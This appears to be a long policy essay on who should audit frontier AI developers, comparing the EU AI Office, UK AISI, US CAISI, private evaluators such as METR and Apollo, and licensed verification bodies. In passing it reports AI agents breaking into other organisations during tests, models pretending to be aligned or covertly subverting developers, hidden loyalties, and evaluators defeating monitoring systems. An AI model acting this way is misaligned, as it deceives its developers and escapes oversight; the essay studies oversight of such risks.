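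The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information (Article 91), run its own evaluation of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). It can also fine developers. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Office could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

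The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine.

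The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered after their agents broke into other organisations weren't enough.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
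| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Can it compel disclosure? | No | No | Yes |
| Has it done so? | No | No | It has sent binding requests for information |
| Can it stop a model? | No | No, but other US officials can | The Commission can, in extreme cases |

The AI Office has the most power but less testing experience. In May 2026, before the Office's powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, which AISI had already tested (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, the Commission was still building secure facilities for its own tests (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). So far, it is known to have used the new powers only to request information.

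Euronews reported that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, which happened during tests. If it doesn't, the AI Office may be unable to investigate some of the most dangerous things developers do before release.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. An official could read all the test results without learning that the developer stopped testing early. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to make them.

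### Why use public auditors at all

A public auditor with legal powers can see things a developer would not volunteer. This matters most for hidden actions, meaning things the developer does that an auditor cannot observe directly. Legal powers also discourage withholding, because a developer that keeps a document from the EU's AI Office risks a fine. However, a law could give private auditors similar powers, so this is partly an argument for compelling disclosure and only partly one for using government employees as auditors.

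Knowledge of secret threats is harder to share with private firms. If a model can explain one difficult step in making a biological weapon, the danger depends on whether real attackers are stuck on that step. Intelligence agencies may know this, but a private auditor probably doesn't. AISI works with Britain's defence laboratory and builds on the expertise of its National Cyber Security Centre, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. CAISI can test models in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

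Partly for this reason, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. It bases this on a comparison of who carries out audits in nine industries, which doesn't measure how well those auditors perform.

Public auditors also have no client to lose, but a government that wants a company's products or investment may not welcome a damaging report about it. Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic when it renamed AISI in February 2025, and the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to \$200 million each with four frontier developers that year. Testers earn the same salary whatever they find, so any pressure would have to come from their superiors.

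The last argument for government audits is that a government has more reason than a developer or its customers to care about all of the harm (H). It would have to deal with the disaster, and the people at risk can vote even if they aren't customers and have no business to withdraw. This incentive is weaker for a disaster that may happen long after the current ministers have left office, and for harm to foreigners, who can't vote in its elections.

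### How many auditors a government would need

According to ABC News, CAISI gets \$10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at about \$80 million. Transformer puts the funding ratio lower, at almost six to one, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. The EU AI Office's resources for testing frontier models are less clear. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, but outside advisers can't replace full-time testers.

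Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits if the risks are high and a few companies dominate the market. They divided the number of people American regulators employ to audit other industries by each industry's revenue, then applied the ratios to a generative AI industry worth \$25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Staff per \$1 billion of revenue | Staff scaled to AI |
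|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

The estimate of "hundreds" of people depends on the assumption that frontier AI is more like the industries at the top of this table. If it is more like credit ratings, a few dozen people would be enough to supervise private auditors.

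The staff counts are rough too. The aviation regulator's budget lists 5,140 people in one division with three areas of responsibility, so Stein and colleagues assign a third of them to the area that includes inspections, then subtract a fifth of that group for enforcement. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work required. If AI revenue quadrupled, the method would produce an estimate of four times as many auditors, even if developers released no more models than before. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits, and call their estimate a first approximation.

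As a check, they also estimated the work needed to audit a single model. In a future where the risks are high, they think each of four large tasks would take 10–100 people a month:

- having experts try to get dangerous help from the model
- bringing out its hidden abilities and tendencies
- studying how people use it
- assessing its effects on society

Together, these four tasks would take 40–400 months of work, or about 3–33 years. An agency auditing all 25 models in the earlier example would need about 80–830 people. If it audited only ten, the number needed to deter lying with the cheaper audits, it would need about 33–330. The true range is probably narrower, since the four tasks are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme, but the estimate supports the idea that a government might need hundreds of auditors.

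Stein and colleagues cite an average salary of up to \$182,000 for an American deep-learning engineer. If CAISI spent its whole current budget on salaries at that level, leaving nothing for computing power or offices, it could employ about 55 people. AISI could employ about 440 at the same salary, although computing costs would reduce this considerably. CAISI's budget is therefore far too small to meet the estimate for a large jurisdiction, while AISI's might reach the lower end.

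Even with enough money, governments would struggle to hire auditors because frontier developers compete for the same few people. METR's experience shows that auditors outside government have this problem too. CAISI has attracted some excellent researchers, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, but attracting a few people who believe in public service is easier than attracting hundreds. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods, which would help most if developers release several models at once.

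### Delays, leaks and staff from the industry

Governments are often slow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests at the end of August, and in mid-October the Commission was still discussing requests rather than findings. By then, about three months had passed since the break-in, not much less than the 110 days between a typical developer's major releases. Some of this delay was unavoidable because the AI Office's powers began only in August.

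Delays before release are more expensive. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In the audit model, holding back a safe AI model costs \$200 million, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. If understaffing causes such delays, doubling that budget would pay for itself by preventing one every 20 years.

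However, the problem is sometimes a lack of time rather than the public auditor. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more time would have improved the test.

Giving officials access to a model also creates more opportunities for someone to steal it or leak details of its weaknesses. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would guard against this, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. Security clearances and classified facilities, which governments already use to protect other dangerous secrets, would help. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping the data confidential. None of these measures would have prevented the August incidents at AISI, where the danger came from what the agents did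 during the test.

Public auditors, like private ones, may employ people who have worked at a developer or hope to. A government could make these employees sell their shares in developers and wait before taking a job with a company they have tested. It probably can't refuse to hire such people, because few others have the skills to do the audits.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Giving up shares is meant to settle such concerns, and his removal may make the next candidate less willing to make similar sacrifices for the job.

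### When the government has something to hide

The White House has also controlled what CAISI can publish. In June 2026, officials told it to stop releasing its model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report could help hackers, but a government can also cite that risk to suppress findings that are merely embarrassing. Developers also have less to fear from an auditor that doesn't publish its reports.

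Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought the ties might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, since being close to the president may help an agency get funding while making it harder to publish unfavorable findings.

OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more money and support. A developer might do this because it wants a competent public tester, or because it prefers a familiar civilian agency to security officials who are more likely to block a release.

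In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman identify a danger that more money wouldn't fix. They consider models with hidden objectives, such as a secret loyalty that makes a model favour one person or institution whenever it can. Every American government body currently in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power but no such reason to look for loyalty to itself.

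The executive also has ways to get a company to build such a model, because it awards contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that hopes for a contract or a quick approval might even make its model more agreeable to the people in power without being asked. A slight bias could matter if thousands of officials use the model to summarise evidence and draft policy.

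Dillingham and colleagues argue from incentives and don't claim that any developer has done this. Their argument applies whichever party is in power, and most strongly to this kind of hidden behaviour. A president has little to gain from overlooking a model's ability to help terrorists, except perhaps to avoid delaying a favoured company.

Under one proposal, Congress would set up its own technical team to test the models government uses and report the results to Congress and, where possible, the public. This would be an improvement, although a Congress controlled by the president's party might not be eager to investigate. Until that team exists, independent researchers would test commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as everyone else.

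That interim measure is probably too weak. Dillingham and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which auditors found a hidden objective only when they had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only query the model failed. Outside researchers testing a commercial model can usually only query it too, and the government might be using a different version. A congressional team would need a legal right to see the weights and training data of the models officials actually use, a right CAISI also lacks.

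## Audits by private bodies that the developer chooses

Like AISI, private evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show a few private evaluators much more than before. These agreements are contracts, so what the public learns depends on their terms.

### What the White House Accord commits developers to

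President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to The National Law Review, it has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
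3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor here examines a company's controls rather than its models. It could conclude that the company's monitoring works as designed without assessing how dangerous the model would be if someone got around that monitoring.

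The accord doesn't define independence, name a payer, set a testing standard or require a company to publish anything. It creates no penalty and puts no agency in charge. A signatory could hire a consultant it knows well, limit the job to a week of interviews, keep the report private and still claim to have complied. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether the four layers could become law.

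### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners are more independent, however, because a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave.

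Anthropic also listed four conditions for an outside evaluator. It needs the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. It also needs financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. But Anthropic doesn't give all its evaluators that freedom. CNA describes three tiers:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
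- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- METR, alone in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Since Anthropic decides which evaluators get more access and freedom, a new evaluator has a reason to be agreeable in its first reviews.

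OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each evaluator a specific task. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of most of these tasks, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises Transluce's.

- Apollo Research will test four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training didn't encourage it, strong tests don't provoke it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
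- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two have also agreed in principle on a study of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

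Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but an assessment written mainly for the developer is closer to consulting than to an audit.

The fullest terms available for each company are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the four claims |
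| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to contest redactions | METR can say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
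| Staff interviews | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Payment | METR takes no ordinary payment from AI companies | No terms reported; Apollo normally charges a fee |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (republished by Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A voluntary standard, AEF-1, does cover the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR (2025)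 contributed to it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme probably satisfies the accord, which requires very little.

### What a developer can hide at each stage

A developer can choose an auditor whose speciality is far from the problem it is worried about, and outsiders may never learn which evaluators it turned down. All four of OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none is designed to measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Outsiders have tested related abilities before, including planning laboratory work and hacking, which OpenAI lists among the external assessments of GPT-5. OpenAI decided which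 subjects outsiders could test in both sets of assessments.

An auditor can have complete freedom within a narrow scope. METR sets its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest training run, but in the first phase it can't switch to a smaller run that looks more suspicious. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A developer that knew of one bad month could try to keep it out of the agreed period. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, but this protects readers only against gaps that Apollo knows about.

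Even when a developer agrees to give auditors access, the data can arrive late or incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. The account doesn't show that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose, but less careful investigators might have based their report on an incomplete record without knowing it.

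A contract can also let the developer withhold information openly. OpenAI has promised not to keep information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find it hard to check OpenAI's reason for withholding a document that Apollo has never seen.

Developers have honest reasons for secrecy, including the risk that an auditor will be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) reports that only approved devices can access most of its services and that its researchers can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret from developers, and *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' privacy.

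According to Reuters, the parties also discussed having developers' employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer in the room would make it harder for employees to speak frankly. A ban on working for two developers at once would leave some companies without a competent auditor, because there are so few. It would also prevent evaluators from comparing companies from the inside.

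The developer may comment on a draft before publication, which helps to catch mistakes. The evaluator can then show readers what changed. When Anthropic planned to revise part of its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The risk report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says that it had seen some of this evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

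The report on the Hugging Face attack is more worrying. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR takes no ordinary payment from OpenAI, so an auditor can go easier on a developer even when it has no fee to lose. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing this influence, which readers couldn't otherwise have discovered.

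A developer that dislikes an auditor's report can decline to renew the contract. A four-month pilot ends without being cancelled, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer is punishing the auditor or has finished the project. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract could reduce the threat of non-renewal by letting the auditor publish what it has found so far and explain why the work stopped.

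### Who decides what the public can read

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

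Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. These statements could all be true, because a developer that controls what counts as confidential could limit what is published without approving the full text.

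More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. The terms Anthropic announced the next day are fairly close to METR's proposal, at least on redactions. OpenAI's terms with Apollo differ more from it, particularly on interviews.

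A right to redact evidence can matter almost as much as a right to redact conclusions. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did encourage subversion, and OpenAI removes the training records that show it. Apollo can still publish the conclusion and point out that the evidence is missing, but readers have to choose between Apollo's word and OpenAI's denial. The removed records might also be real trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that, to judge the risk, an evaluator sometimes needs information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property.

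An opinion article in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version. This seems better than leaving the decision to the developer, because it is hard to tell whether a developer is withholding something for security or to avoid embarrassment. The developer and the auditor could name such a reviewer in their contract without waiting for a law. They would still have to agree on someone whom the developer trusts with its secrets and the public trusts to resist pressure from the developer.

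### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI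 had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their open letter. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests contact with evaluators was part of the case, though perhaps not the main part. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

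Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't done so so far. METR published a study of weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI named METR as one of four evaluators in November.

The effect on other employees could still be serious. An auditor needs them most for learning about hidden actions, such as ignoring a warning, because these may leave few records. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may decide to say less, even if OpenAI had good reasons that it can't publish. With a list of approved contacts, employees at least know when they are allowed to talk, but the company gets to choose the witnesses. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would deter most people with a complaint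 about OpenAI.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true account from a single witness may never become public.

### The case for leaving most audits to private bodies

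Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to carry out most audits. They argue that companies shouldn't check themselves and that society shouldn't depend entirely on governments to have enough expertise, staff and agility. Private audits would also spread power, because no single government can suppress an embarrassing finding if several organisations can examine the model. Dillingham and colleagues warn that such suppression could happen if audits are left to the executive branch.

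The work done so far supports the claim about private auditors' skill. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The October study of OpenAI's monitoring had a similar result. It took two people, one each from METR and Redwood, three weeks, and a government probably could not have done it with fewer.

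But Brundage and colleagues attach demanding conditions. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and the field would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the developers they audit. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of confirming the developer's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions, and their boards, and sometimes regulators, would get the unredacted report. An "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

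The 2026 agreements meet a few of these conditions. For example, METR controls its own conclusions at Anthropic. But the terms aren't standard, since Anthropic alone has three sets, and nobody can disqualify a bad auditor. Most of the conditions would take decisions away from the developer, so the argument for private auditors does not support letting developers choose them.

The sector also has too few people for the work. Apollo's six people will do about 24 months of work in their four months at OpenAI. METR's six at Anthropic can do about 22 in the 110 days between typical major releases. Stein and colleagues estimated that four large tasks on a single model would take 40–400 months of work. The comparison is rough, because neither team is attempting all four tasks, but it suggests how much they will have to leave out. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed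 the accord, it would need 36 of its fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes the same complaint in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Security vendors like his may profit if demand for testing grows. Krell would still rather have METR there than not. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

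More money would eventually enlarge the sector, but developers would still hold the power. If a hundred competent evaluators were looking for work, a developer could more easily replace one that criticized it. The current shortage of evaluators gives METR some bargaining power, because OpenAI would struggle to find a replacement whose approval meant as much.

### What a clean report can establish

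A voluntary audit gives the strongest evidence when it finds a problem. If METR reports that it got past a company's monitoring, the weakness is real regardless of why the company invited METR, and the company can fix it.

A clean report is harder to interpret because the developer chose to be audited. In the earlier example, five of the 25 models are dangerous. If developers know which five, and volunteer 12 safe models and one dangerous one, about 8% of the audited models are dangerous, compared with a third of the other 12. Someone who assumed that the unaudited models resembled the audited ones would underestimate the share that are dangerous by a factor of about four.

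In this example, a developer's decision to volunteer for an audit lowers the chance that its model is dangerous from 20% to 8%. If the audit detects half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a clean result lowers that chance further, to about 4%, which is a smaller reduction than the one from volunteering. Volunteering is reassuring only if developers of dangerous models fear being caught. If they expect a weak audit to miss the danger, they may all volunteer too, and a clean report then leaves a 12% chance that the model is dangerous.

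In practice, evaluators mostly examine the same few developers, which volunteer for it. METR's website lists eight reviews, tests and security exercises from March to early November 2026, each covering a single named developer, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. Six were about Anthropic, two about OpenAI, and none about Google, Meta or xAI. METR has also run a pilot covering several companies at once, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

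If a developer has to approve each report before publication, it can also release only the favourable ones, and the public would see a series of clean results. Announcing an audit in advance makes this harder. Because Anthropic has announced that SecureBio is reviewing its chapter on biological and chemical weapons, people would notice if no review appeared.

A voluntary system also can't deter the developers it most needs to deter, because they can decline every audit. In the audit model, if audits detect half of dangerous models, a developer must face a 40% chance of an audit for lying to be unprofitable. Customers could treat a refusal as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyers would, but the developer can cite trade secrets or the shortage of qualified auditors as its reason.

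## Private auditors under public rules

A law can require every frontier developer to undergo an audit and have private firms carry it out. The US has audited company accounts this way for decades. Several US states, members of Congress and the EU are now trying versions of this for AI.

Requiring audits by law solves the worst problem with voluntary audits, which is that a developer can decline them. But an auditor can still do the work badly, and the designs differ in who can punish the auditor for that.

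### Four designs

The simplest design is a legal duty to hire an auditor. The legislature decides which developers need an audit and what it should cover. Each developer then picks an auditor, agrees a fee and provides the evidence, and the auditor writes a report for the developer, a regulator or the public. The state can penalise a developer that skips its audit, but it has little power over the auditor. Victims might sue the auditor, and other clients might stop trusting it. But the developer is best placed to punish the auditor, because it can hire someone else next year, and it is more likely to do so after a strict audit than a lax one.

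In the audit model, this duty raises the audit rate to 100%. With the \$800 million penalty, lying is unprofitable as long as auditors detect and report at least 20% of dangerous models. If auditors don't report 40% of the dangerous models they detect, they have to detect at least a third of them. These thresholds are low, but an audit could still fall short if the law only requires auditors to check whether the developer followed its own procedures.

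A government can also license private auditors. It decides what outcomes it wants and approves several auditors to check for them. Each developer then hires one of these auditors. If an auditor does poor work, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

Alternatively, a public body can assign the auditors. It keeps a list of qualified firms, sends one to each developer and pays it from a levy or a common pool, as in Gujarat. The public body, rather than the developer, can then punish a bad auditor by withholding pay or future work. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a compromise in which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. That would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, although they could still negotiate the price unless the rules fixed it.

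In the last design, public employees run the most sensitive tests and private firms do the rest. The public body can use any of the punishments above, and it is more likely to know when an auditor deserves one because it can repeat some of the work itself. It needs its own testers to do that, and most governments have few.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for licensing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI governance. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in the market they propose.

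They think the usual ways of regulating AI have two weaknesses. Legislatures and agencies can't turn a general demand for safety into technical requirements quickly enough. If they leave that job to industry bodies, private companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark want to separate the two jobs:

1. The government sets the outcomes. These can be numbers, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank approves, or principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
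2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcomes.
3. The law requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators and writes rules to keep them honest and competing.

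Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each, so a small country could use a regulator it couldn't afford to build. They don't claim the approach suits every case.

Frontier AI may be one of the hard cases. A government can judge some private regulators by counting fraudulent transactions, but AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to use as a measure. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% under a good regulator and 3% under a bad one. The bad regulator would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for the good one. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, perhaps by planting dangers in models to see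 which regulators find them. That takes much of the technical skill that the government lacked, which was the reason for using private regulators.

Most American bills use a narrower version of the idea, which replaces private regulators with independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO checks whether a developer achieves the outcomes set by the government, but may not have the power to penalise it. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted this version to state legislatures.

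### Competition for the developer's business

In July 2026, the policy analyst Keller Scholl called the idea "catastrophically flawed" in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He argues that if developers choose their IVO, each IVO will apply the minimum rules the government allows and compete on speed and price, because anything stricter loses customers. Credit-rating agencies also had official recognition but still competed for the banks' business.

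Scholl adds that punishments for bad auditors tend to be small. An accounting firm that audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of \$745,000. He also expects customers to put little pressure on auditors to be strict. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspector because a fire could hurt her, but a company buying an AI model may be happy with a lax IVO if most of the harm would fall on other people.

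Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, reply in effect that the government keeps final authority. It can revoke an IVO's licence if its plan turns out to be misleading, its independence is compromised or its methods go out of date. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the argument. He and Hadfield also expect developers to want verification, because courts, insurers and large customers would treat a verified developer better. Under a bill in Ohio, for example, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

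But the Ohio rule would give a developer the same protection whichever licensed IVO it chose, so the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the least demanding one. The government's control over licences therefore matters more when verification brings legal rewards.

Scholl's objection to the obvious fix, assigning IVOs at random, is less convincing. He says it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. IVOs would no longer compete for developers' business, but they could compete on accuracy if an agency gave more assignments to those that find the most planted dangers and raise the fewest false alarms.

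### When the threat to revoke a licence is believable

An IVO that fears for its licence risks losing all its clients, not just one. Suppose, as before, that an honest finding costs it a client worth \$3 million over five years. If it hides the danger, it keeps that client but may lose its licence. With n equally valuable clients, honesty pays only if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

where p is the chance that hiding a danger leads to revocation. An IVO with five clients would have to face at least a 20% chance. If only one hidden danger in ten ever comes to light, it would need ten clients, and only six companies signed the White House Accord. So the threat is probably too weak by itself, even if the government revokes the licence every time it discovers a hidden danger.

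The government might not revoke an IVO's license every time. Suppose three IVOs share the market, and a developer can't release a model without verification. In the audit model, 20 safe models need verification each year, so closing one IVO would leave about seven of them without a verifier. If the other two IVOs had no spare staff, the delays would cost about \$1.3 billion. The IVOs can do this calculation too.

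Large accounting firms have benefited from this problem. Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002 over its work for Enron, leaving four big firms. In 2005, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for \$456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have left only three big firms. Smaller firms can't count on such restraint. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permanently barred BF Borgers, an accounting firm with many small clients, from auditing listed companies, and its clients had to find new auditors.

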